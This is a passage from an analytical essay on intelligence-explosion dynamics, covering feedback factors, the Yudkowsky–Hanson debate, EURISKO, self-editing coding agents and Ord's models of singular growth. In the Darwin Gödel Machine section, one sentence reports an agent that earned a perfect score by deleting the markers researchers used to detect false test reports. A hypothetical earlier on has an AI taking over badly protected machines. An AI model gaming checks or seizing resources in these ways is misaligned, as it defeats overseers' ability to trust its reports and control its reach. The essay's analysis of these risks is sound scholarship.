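He then imagined a compiler that usually runs out of time before it has tried all its optimisations. Once it is 20 per cent faster, it can do 20 per cent more optimising in the same time. That adds a fifth of the original gain, or 4 percentage points, and the next round adds a fifth of that. The compiler becomes 20, then 24, then 24.8 per cent faster than the original. Here k is 0.2, so the limit is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25 per cent. Yampolskiy suggests a first gain of perhaps 20 per cent and a second of 3 per cent, with no further gains after a few more rounds.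 Both sets of figures are illustrative.

With a k of 0.9, the same first gain would eventually make the compiler 200 per cent faster, or three times its original speed, which is ten times the first gain. The process still stops, and by the fiftieth round the compiler gains only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The table shows the total gain, as a multiple of the first, for several values of k.

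| k | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million |

A process that will stop at 100 and one that will grow forever differ by less than 10 per cent after ten rounds. Ten rounds of AI development could easily take years, and the measurements would be much noisier than these figures.

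Fermi's team could predict how many layers the pile would need to become critical. As k approaches 1, the total S grows without limit, so its inverse shrinks towards zero. Every night during construction, the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. They plotted a version of the inverse, adjusted for the size of the pile, against the number of layers. The points headed for zero at the layer where the pile would become critical.

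Something similar might work for AI. Researchers could give a system one initial improvement, let it run until the gains stopped, and repeat the experiment with each new model. If the total gain rose from 2 to 5 to 20 times the first gain, k would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. But they would need a common unit for counting improvements, which are much harder to count than neutrons.

### Improvements are not neutrons

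Yudkowsky called his analogy inexact, mainly because neutrons are all alike, as are the nuclei they split, whereas an AI has to invent a new improvement each time. He thought it might still make sense to take a broad view and ask what the average k is.

An average value of k can mislead, because k may change as the work goes on. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.02 every round as the easier improvements run out. The gains grow for the first ten rounds, reaching 2.8 times the first, and an observer who saw this acceleration might well predict an explosion. Then k drops below 1, the gains shrink, and total improvement levels off at about 46 times the first gain.

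*Why AI may not foom* (2013) gives a reason to expect a downward drift. A program's efficiency has a ceiling, and programmers tend to get the largest gains early, by choosing the right kind of algorithm, and smaller and smaller gains from refining the details. This argument is convincing for a program with one fixed task but less so for an AI as a whole, because a new idea can replace the task. For example, the Transformer overtook the LSTM without anyone having to perfect the LSTM first.

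In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky described how k might drift upwards. He imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power, by renting it or by taking over badly protected machines. Even if this made the work only ten times faster, the changes would take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement would also run on the larger system, so it would be more likely to lead to others, much as a neutron in a larger pile is more likely to hit something before it escapes.

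The extra computing power still comes from outside the system. Yampolskiy would not count it as recursive self-improvement, since a system that buys more memory has not become better at improving itself, whereas one that designs a better kind of memory has. If an AI's improvement became self-sustaining only after a 10,000-fold expansion in computing power, that would show how much its k depended on hardware. The owners of that hardware might then have some influence over when the AI crosses the threshold.

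Several of Yudkowsky's readers thought the reactor story weakened his argument, because Fermi had a precise model and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable. Fermi's model told him roughly where the pile would become critical, and he could test it as he went. One reader thought that if anyone in the debate resembled Fermi, it was Hanson, who at least claimed to have a theory that made definite predictions. Another replied that Hanson's theory was only a rough trend fitted to a few historical events. A third defended the story as a warning that shortly before a takeoff, leading researchers might still be unsure whether it would take months or decades.

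Yudkowsky had also written that economists did not seem to study where discoveries come from. Hanson and another commenter pointed him to the literature on endogenous growth, which treats new ideas as a product of the economy, and he withdrew the remark. Hanson claimed only that these models were at least as disciplined by reality as Yudkowsky's theories, not that they were as exact as Fermi's.

Smyth's account strengthens the readers' objection. Fermi's early values of k, which came from experiments on samples of the pile's materials, were too low, and the pile reached its critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. A team that had trusted those estimates and stopped measuring would have built past the threshold. Fermi could calculate that a threshold existed, but he needed the nightly foil readings to find where it was. The reactor story is a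 good argument for measuring k, but it gives no reason to think that k for AI is close to 1.

### Why UberTool and Engelbart would not take off

Hanson's example of an imaginary company, UberTool, raises the same question about k. UberTool's tools can improve one another quickly when the loop between them is short and each tool helps the next a lot. The company's plan works only if that loop keeps going inside the company.

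Yudkowsky told Hanson that such a company would need an invention on the scale of animal brains or human brains, and that one on the scale of farming would not be enough. He expected a company with ordinary tools to fail because other people make most of the progress it uses. If it produces 1 per cent of that progress itself, a tool that makes its staff 50 per cent more productive speeds up the total by only half a per cent. He compared this to a pile in which only 1 per cent of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. He argued that a 50 per cent gain, followed by gains of 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, would not let the company outpace a world with a thousand times as many brains.

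This is close to Hanson's own explanation, that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would be different. Yudkowsky thought that if the tool was itself a mind, it could take over more and more of the outsiders' work, until nearly the whole cycle ran inside the company. Hanson asked why anyone who found UberTool absurd should find this reasonable.

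They discussed the same question using the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built some of the first modern computer tools and then lost its funding. Hanson thought it significant that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a computer could improve. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text is better than using a typewriter. But suppose he thought that dealing with the typewriter took up ten times as much of a writer's effort as it really did. A tool that he expected to make writers 20 per cent more productive would then make them only 2 per cent more productive. The rest of the work, thinking of good sentences and good arguments, happens in parts of the brain that a mouse can't improve. Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had designed for users like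 himself, when most users were not like him. His example of what ordinary organisations do with software was the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, which took more than a year and input from 43 people and still came out badly.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than they were in 1950, even at building better computers. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant gain was only the part that went back into making better tools, and that most office work doesn't feed back in that way. Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. He argued that many inventions had let people change things that were previously fixed, and that each had made further growth possible.

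One reader thought that Engelbart had more or less succeeded. The reader argued that nobody could lay out a modern chip with two billion transistors without the previous generation of computers, so the loop Engelbart described was running all over the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that the mouse had spread everywhere, but as part of ordinary economic growth.

The same loop can have a very small k inside one team and a much larger one across an industry. A team that does 1 per cent of the work gets back about 1 per cent of the benefit, however well its tools improve one another. Engelbart's case is good evidence that tools will not put a small group far ahead if people still have to do the thinking, but it is weaker evidence about tools that can do the thinking themselves. Yudkowsky made up the figures of 20 and 2 per cent, so nobody knows how close Engelbart's team came to a cycle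 that kept itself going.

### EURISKO, which could rewrite its own rules

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, built around 1980, came nearer to being a mind that improves itself. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, including some for inventing and changing other heuristics, which could also be applied to themselves. For instance, it started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and later moved on to cases close to the extremes. It helped to design computer chips, and it designed a fleet of spaceships that won the championship of the war game Traveller, although EURISKO had never played against a human.

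EURISKO then stopped improving because each new rule led to too few others, and Lenat could not push the program any further. He had been weeding out bad rules throughout, so even the early gains were partly his. According to Yudkowsky's summary of Lenat, most of the conceptual effort in building EURISKO went into finding a way to write rules that could usually be changed without breaking.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stopped improving because it lacked insight. In his view, it changed its rules blindly or by some simple procedure, so it could find only improvements close to the rules it already had, and it eventually ran out of them. Lenat thought the cause was that it had too little knowledge, and Hanson found that plausible.

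EURISKO couldn't settle the matter because it was short of both. A program with the same sort of loop and a great deal of knowledge would be a better test. Large language models have made such programs possible, because they have absorbed far more knowledge than Lenat's staff could have typed in.

### Self-improving programs of 2025 and 2026

People give Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve a starting program and an automatic test. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more suggestions. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported that the system had found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method.

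AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this closes a feedback loop, but a very weak one. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5 per cent. These measurements illustrate the same limit as Yudkowsky's typewriter example. For k to reach 1, the 1 per cent saving would have to help AlphaEvolve find another saving of the same size. Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle took months.

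Unlike AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites part of itself. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model surrounded by ordinary software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The agent edits that software, and the new version makes the next round of edits. The system keeps earlier versions as well as the current best, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to an excellent one.

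Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system's changes to its own code included better tools for editing files and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them. The underlying language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing which version to modify next stayed the same.

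The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, and that version improved less. This is the most useful result for estimating k, because it shows that better agents were better at making agents, so k was above zero. It does not show that k was close to 1. A test score is also a poor stand-in for a neutron count, since it cannot go above 100 per cent and the last few problems may be much harder than the first.

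A score can also mislead in other ways. In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that the agents that scored best were not reliably the ones whose descendants improved most. Their program therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants do, which amounts to selecting for a high k instead of a high score. The program produced better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computing time.

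*Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, also let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes the changes. The agents added a memory of earlier attempts and ways to track their own performance, and some of these additions also helped when the researchers moved them to a different kind of task. The language model again stayed the same.

These results suggest that Lenat was partly right. Programs that know a lot can find useful changes in ordinary software, whereas EURISKO could do so only in a language built specially for it. But knowledge has not made the loop self-sustaining. All three self-editing systems improve the software around a language model while the model does most of the thinking, so they share the weakness that Yudkowsky saw in Engelbart's tools. Improving the model as well would require training, and a round of training costs far more than a round of editing.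 When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, their methods fell well short of the human one.

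## What does recursion add, and could growth become infinitely fast?

The self-editing programs of 2025 and 2026 rewrote the software around a language model but left the model unchanged. Recursion in Yudkowsky's sense begins when an AI improves the part of itself that does the thinking, which in these programs is the model.

In a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky traced bridge building back through several levels. Natural selection built human brains. People used those brains to work out the methods of science, used the methods to discover how gravity works, and used that knowledge to build bridges. But building bridges has not improved human brains, and throughout recorded history the top level has stayed almost fixed while everything below it changed.

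An AI could connect the bottom level to the top. Suppose someone asks it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If it succeeds, it can install the new version and start its next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky expressed the difference as a change of equation. When a fixed mind works on something, its progress y depends only on how long it has been working:

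y = F(t)

With recursion, the rate of progress depends on how much progress there has already been:

dy/dt = F(y)

Here dy/dt is how fast y is rising at a given moment. He used such equations to explain why past growth might be a poor guide to the future once AI starts improving itself. He did not think anyone could solve them to predict what a real AI would do.

### The investor who spent the interest

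In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of 5 December 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The man then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500 too. He has used past earnings to raise his income, but only once, so his cumulative earnings now grow by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000.

Suppose he instead owned $100,000 of bonds paying 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the interest. His holdings would grow by 4 per cent a year and double about every 18 years, because the bonds he added would earn interest that he could use to buy more.

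Yudkowsky's test for strong feedback was to add to the stock and see whether the rate rises. Suppose a man who buys bonds finds $10,000. If he buys $100 of bonds every year whatever happens, the money does not change his later income. If he always invests half of any money he finds, it adds $5,000 to his bonds and $250 to his yearly income. If he invested only a tenth of 1 per cent, he would also have a feedback loop, but a very weak one.

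Yudkowsky then applied the test to Intel, the chip maker. A reader had argued that chip engineers already use computers, so Moore's law must already be recursive. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Yudkowsky used the term loosely for computing speed and took the doubling period to be 18 months. Here the windfall would be giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy the design. He guessed that the next doubling would then take perhaps 17 months, and that it might take 19 with computers from ten years in the past.

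A reader who had worked at Intel told Yudkowsky that the effect would be much larger. Engineers there relied heavily on simulations, and the reader estimated that chip design time would shrink almost in proportion to computing power. But the manufacturing process limited how many transistors would fit on a chip, and improving that process took many physical experiments, which faster computers would not speed up. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations. The feedback was apparently strong in design and weak in manufacturing, in which case manufacturing would limit the overall rate of progress.

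### Chip researchers who run on their own chips

To make the feedback as strong as possible, Yudkowsky imagined that the chip researchers were software running on the chips they designed. He also assumed that the rest of the economy ran on the same chips, that robots sped up equally, and that physical limits were still far away.

Let s be the speed of computers, starting at 1. With human researchers, speed grows exponentially with time t, so s = e^t in suitable units of time. But chips improve because researchers work on them, so the formula should use y, the amount of time the researchers have experienced, giving s = e^y. For human researchers y and t are the same, so the historical record fits both formulas equally well.

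For researchers who run on the chips, experienced time passes s times as fast as calendar time. Therefore

dy/dt = s = e^y

Dividing both sides by e^y and adding up from the start gives 1 − e^(−y) = t, or

y = −ln(1 − t) and s = 1/(1 − t)

As t approaches 1, both quantities grow without limit. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular. If speed doubles every 18 months of experienced time, one unit of t is about 2.16 years (1.5 ÷ ln 2), so computers become infinitely fast after about 26 months.

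Very little of this growth happens early. One day before the end, the researchers are running about 790 times faster than at the start but have experienced only about 14 years of work. One second before the end, they have experienced 39 years. The rest of their infinite working time falls within the final second, where the assumptions are least believable.

Yudkowsky did not believe them either. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and pointed out that known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in finite time. He also thought it left out the most interesting part of the problem, since the researchers become faster but no more intelligent. But the scenario easily passes his test, because chips from six doublings ahead would make the researchers' progress 64 times as fast.

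The same reasoning applies to delays. If human engineers would have needed ten years to get past some obstacle, the software researchers also need ten years of experienced time. If they are running 64 times faster when they meet it, that takes about eight weeks of calendar time.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" in two senses. One is accelerating growth, which someone would still have to show in any particular case. The other is a loop in which each factor helps the next. Such loops are common, and whether they accelerate growth is a separate question. For example, a larger population produces more inventions, cheaper transport creates larger markets that let many industries produce on a larger scale, and tougher equipment lets people farm and mine in more places. Economists already had many models with such loops, and Hanson thought that lasting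 acceleration was rare. The best evidence for it was the overall history of human growth, but even there he saw three sudden jumps in the growth rate, not a continuous rise.

He also objected that the chip model left out factors found in even the simplest models of economic growth. Economists usually treat labour as a single quantity that combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. A model that tracks only speed of thought assumes the other three stay constant.

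Yudkowsky answered that, if anything, this made his estimate too low. Someone with chips a hundred times faster could run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, run a hundred times as many researchers, or do a mixture of both. They would pick whatever worked best, so the result would be at least as good as the hundredfold speed-up. This is a good answer about labour, but it does not deal with factories, money and physical experiments, which Yudkowsky had assumed would speed up along with the researchers. The Intel reader's account suggests that some of them would not.

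Yudkowsky also denied that recursion always leads to acceleration. He told Hanson that a recursive process could be stuck for a billion years if its output was flat, and he explained self-optimising compilers this way. He saw recursion as a difference between two versions of a system, such as Intel with and without engineers who run on its chips. Hanson still could not see where a "tremendous" effect ended and a "fractional" one began.

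The table shows what Yudkowsky's substitution does to several kinds of progress.

| Progress of a fixed mind | Equation with recursion | Growth with recursion |
|---|---|---|
| No progress: y stays at 5 | dy/dt = 5 | Linear |
| Slowing: y = √t | dy/dt = √y | Roughly t²/4 |
| Linear: y = t | dy/dt = y | Exponential |
| Speeding up: y = t² | dy/dt = y² | Infinite at a finite date |
| Exponential: y = e^t | dy/dt = e^y | Infinite at a finite date |

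Hanson suspected that the substitution did more than add feedback, and the top row supports him. There, a process that made no progress now makes steady progress, because F used to give the level reached and now gives the rate of progress. Yudkowsky said that with less than proportional returns, the recursive version would be slower than the original. The second row contradicts this, since t²/4 soon overtakes √t and stays ahead.

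The substitution makes sense for the chip researchers because the speed of their chips is the rate at which they gain working time. For an AI that improves itself in other ways, someone would first have to explain why the level of its past progress should equal the rate of its future progress.

### Must it either flatline or explode?

In December 2008 Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim, that a process which improves itself in this way "should either flatline or blow up". He reasoned from two earlier episodes. Natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on brains, which had improved at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Human brains, which were nearly constant, had produced technology that grew exponentially or a little faster. If the technology now improved the brains, he saw no reason to expect progress to continue at a pace humans would find normal. He thought a gentle takeoff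 would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

Hanson compared this to a business plan. Suppose a company analyses many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them fall into two groups. In one group it loses its million-dollar investment, and in the other it makes billions. It concludes that investors should back it even if the second group has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being right. Investors would refuse, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many of the company's models predict such returns.

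Yudkowsky replied that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, do grow like that. He added that problems such as bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations slow human economies but would not apply to a single mind. Hanson agreed that things sometimes explode, but argued that being able to model an explosion is little evidence of how likely one is.

The claim is also too strong mathematically. Suppose capability A grows according to dA/dt = kA^p, where k sets the starting speed and p determines how the rate changes as A rises. Growth is exponential only when p = 1. In the table below, the first doubling takes one year in every case.

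| Exponent p | Years to grow 1,024-fold | Years to grow about a millionfold | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 2,470 | Never |
| 0.9 | 14 | 42 | Never |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | Never |
| 1.1 | 7.5 | 11 | In year 15 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | In year 4 |

None of these processes stops growing. With an exponent of 0.9, growth slows, and a thousandfold rise takes 14 years. With 1.1, it takes half as long. Both would look much like ordinary exponential growth for years, even though only the second eventually becomes infinitely fast. The middle ground is narrow only if growth has to stay exactly exponential for ever.

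Growth may also stay near a steady rate because developers adjust their spending to keep it there. Yudkowsky himself suggested this kind of mechanism when he tried to explain Moore's law without strong feedback. Perhaps customers respond about equally to each multiplication of computing power, so Intel spends only what it needs to achieve the usual improvement. It would then spend more when chips become harder to improve and less when they become easier. Steady growth would not require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. An AI developer could behave the same way as long as people control its budget and are satisfied with the pace.

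Hanson quoted a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim, that the AI would miss "the human timescale keyhole" and so would seem to us either very slow or very fast. This version concerns the speed of growth, not the shape of the curve. An AI whose abilities doubled every week would be growing exponentially, so its abilities would never become infinite in a finite time, but it would still leave people behind within months. The weaker version is more plausible because nothing obvious ties machine research to human speeds once people no longer take part, though it is less convincing while they still do.

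He also said that his analysis ruled out, among other things, an AI that its programmers push smoothly past the level of a very intelligent human and that keeps improving smoothly without ever gaining insight into its own workings. In mathematics, the models of 2026 are beginning to resemble this. However, he expected the explosion to begin when an AI could do AI theory, and Epoch AI's test found the models much weaker at inventing training methods. They therefore do not yet clearly contradict his prediction.

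### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) worked out what a feedback loop needs to produce singular growth. He began with continuous models, in which capability A rises at a rate f(A) that depends only on its current level.

To find out how long the rise takes, divide it into many small steps. The time needed for each is the size of the step divided by the speed at that level. Adding up all the steps from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

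t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

Growth is singular if this sum is finite and f never falls to zero as A grows. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the sum is 1, so capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the sum is infinite and growth is exponential.

Economists' models of AI research usually take f to be a power of A, as in the table above. In those models, any growth that is faster than exponential is also singular. Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A ln A. The growth rate rises for ever, yet the sum still has no limit, and the solution is

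A = A₀^(e^t)

Starting from 2, capability reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, about 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. It outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Doublings that take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on produce the same kind of growth.

This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly as A grew, in proportion to the logarithm of A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the same equation in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thought such growth was a narrow possibility in continuous models, since even mild diminishing returns would make growth slower than exponential.

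He doubted that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A singular model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the rise before it breaks down. Ord's historical example is human population growth. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population's size. More people had more ideas, and those ideas supported more people. The growth eventually slowed, but it lasted long enough to be a counterexample to the idea that strong feedback must quickly die out or explode. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that human brains hardly changed during that growth.

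### Why the length of each step matters

Continuous models assume that every improvement instantly speeds up the next, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the sound has to travel between them before it can be amplified again. At a distance of 30 metres, this takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI development, a step may take months or years.

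Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time. If the generation time stays the same, singular growth is impossible, because only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

If each step adds A² to capability A, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. It grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. The corresponding continuous model reaches infinity in exactly one generation time, when the stepwise process has only doubled.

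Singular growth becomes possible again if the steps get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth step and ΔAₙ the amount it adds. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … has no limit.

If the step times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite amount, even infinitely many steps can't raise capability by more than that amount. But if the step times add up to a finite amount and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many steps happen before a finite date, and together they carry capability past every level.

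The size of the improvements therefore matters little. They can even shrink, as long as they shrink slowly enough. Ord calls the requirement that the step times add up to a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner covers infinitely many ever shorter distances. Steps lasting 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … of a year satisfy it, because they add up to about 20 months. Steps lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of a year do not, because their sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

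Ord illustrates how sharp the threshold is with two extreme processes, both starting at A = 1. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. This never produces a singularity, but A reaches a number 620 digits long in just over two years. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This does produce a singularity, but it takes about a century, and after nineteen years A is only a little over 20. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will be over any period that people would live to see.

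Generation time, which is how long one loop takes, is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much the loop achieves. Quadrupling in two seconds gives the same doubling time as doubling in one. If each step takes the same time but multiplies the total by more than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in a finite time. Ord expects this distinction to matter in practice, because he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

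### A floor on the generation time

The simplest example of singular growth with discrete steps is older than the 2008 debate. Ord credits it to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on the new machines then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

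At the end of year 4, computing speed is infinite. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the machines don't have to double in speed each time. The total time is still finite if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Now suppose that each doubling must take at least three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips. The table shows the level reached by the end of each period, counting only completed doublings.

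| Years since start | Every doubling takes 2 years | Shrinking, with a 1-year floor | Shrinking, with a 3-month floor | Shrinking, with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | Infinite |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 512 | – |
| 10 | 32 | 512 | 537 million | – |

With the three-month floor, growth settles into an exponential that multiplies the level by 16 every year. Until three months before the infinite date, nobody could distinguish this from the process with no floor by looking at the results alone. They would need to know what takes the time, such as how long the factory needs.

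A floor makes growth exponential only if each step multiplies capability by a constant factor. If each step added a constant amount, growth would be linear.

In AI, the most obvious candidate for a floor is the time it takes to train each new model from scratch. An improvement to the basic design or to the early stages of training usually helps only once a new model is trained, and training a leading model takes a long time. If every generation requires such a training run, each cycle of improvement takes at least as long as the run.

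Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 analysis Ord discusses, considered a way round this. Each generation of AI might find changes that make the next one quicker to train and run. If these speed-ups continued for ever and grew fast enough, infinitely many generations could be trained in a finite time. Eth and Davidson did not suggest that the speed-ups could continue for ever, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

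For growth to become infinitely fast, the time needed to develop each generation of AI would have to keep shrinking, with no lower limit. Suppose a training run takes four months, and each generation cuts the computing power needed for a given capability to a quarter. The developer can use a factor of two from that gain to make the next model more capable and the other factor of two to halve the training time. The runs then take four months, two months, one month and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. If the developer instead uses the whole gain to make models more capable, every run still takes four months. And if each model needs two weeks of testing that nobody can shorten, there can be at most 26 generations a year.

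Some improvements don't require retraining a model from scratch. An agent can redesign the software around a language model in seconds, and developers can refine an existing model. But these short loops cover only part of what makes an AI better. Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. The limited gains of the self-editing programs are consistent with this. At the other extreme, designing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips takes decades.

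So retraining is a strong argument against infinite growth, but a weaker one against dangerously fast growth. If the minimum doubling time were four months, capability could rise eightfold in a year. If it were one week, capability could rise more than four million billion-fold, if nothing else stopped it first. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

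### How an explosion might end

Ord combines these limits into a sequence of phases. At first, human researchers drive progress and capability grows exponentially at its familiar rate. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential during this phase. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the system approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

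He does not claim that the phases must follow this pattern. The pattern rests on the assumptions that each trip round the loop multiplies capability by about the same factor, and that the loop stops getting shorter before capability reaches its limit. If improvements became harder to find early on, for example, the fast exponential might never appear. Any forecast therefore needs an estimate of how quickly improvements become harder to find.

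Several limits could end the process, and they may apply at very different levels of capability. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. It would also be limited by the energy and matter within reach. Long before that, silicon chips might reach the limits of their design, or neural networks might be far from the best use of those chips. Training data may lack information that people have never written down. An AI might also get stuck because of a weakness in the system that started the process.

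Ord's list gives good reasons to doubt the common assumption that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence. It also implies that two explosions could end at different levels, depending on where each began.

A short record of accelerating progress is not enough to predict which of these outcomes is coming. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite. Slow growth at one level can also give way to much faster growth at another, or the reverse. Ord treats measurements of acceleration as weak evidence and would combine them with information about how far the generation time can fall. The choice of scale matters too, since an infinite average time between errors may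 mean only that a system gets every answer right on a narrow set of tasks.

Near the end of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord warns that progress could be dangerous even without any of these curves. Suppose automation made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old rate. He doubts that safety research, or society's ability to understand and respond, would speed up as much. The gap between competitors would also widen, since a company three months behind the leader would be behind by two and a half years of progress at the old rate.

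## How much more does a more intelligent mind achieve?

If each generation of AI is somewhat more intelligent than the last, whether progress speeds up depends on how much more the better mind can achieve, especially at designing its successor. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms for itself. These let it think more or better, and it can reinvest that thinking in further improvements. The return is how much extra thinking it gets for the thinking it put in.

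He described three outcomes, depending on the multiplication factor k. If k is below 1, the process fizzles. For example, if achievement rises only with the logarithm of effort, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 6.908, and adding that gain to the next round's work raises the result only to 6.915. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up growth as it takes over more of the world's work. If k is well above 1 and the gains come back quickly, without a wait for new chip factories, the result is an explosion.

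Yudkowsky did not think anyone could choose between these by extending a historical trend. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law showed the trend continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that such machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should produce a faster one. Hanson defended his comparison with farming and industry by arguing that it is easy to invent theories about causes nobody can measure. Yudkowsky objected that everyone who argues by comparison picks a different one. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one online commenter chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true.

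Both complaints are fair. Yudkowsky's approach is better in principle, but only if some evidence limits what the hidden causes could be. He looked for such evidence in evolution and computer chess.

### More minds, faster minds, larger minds, better minds

Someone with a fixed amount of computing power could use it to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. In an informal ranking, Yudkowsky expected the lowest returns from more minds, higher returns from faster and larger ones, and the highest from better-designed ones.

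Faster researchers can achieve more than a larger number of slower ones because some work has to happen in order. A researcher who works ten times as fast can do the work of ten slower ones by taking their tasks in turn, but ten slower researchers can't always finish a ten-year project in one year. A mind running a million times faster than a human would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, but it would still have to wait for the outside world. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, for example, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky noticed that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, while telescopes and particle accelerators run on packed schedules. He took this as a sign that thinking is scarcer than equipment in most fields.

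Yudkowsky argued that one larger mind can achieve more than many smaller ones because the parts of one mind can share information far more easily than separate minds can. His example was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, and a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which substantially weakens the evidence.

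He put design first because no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He added that in most fields where software is visibly improving, modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one.

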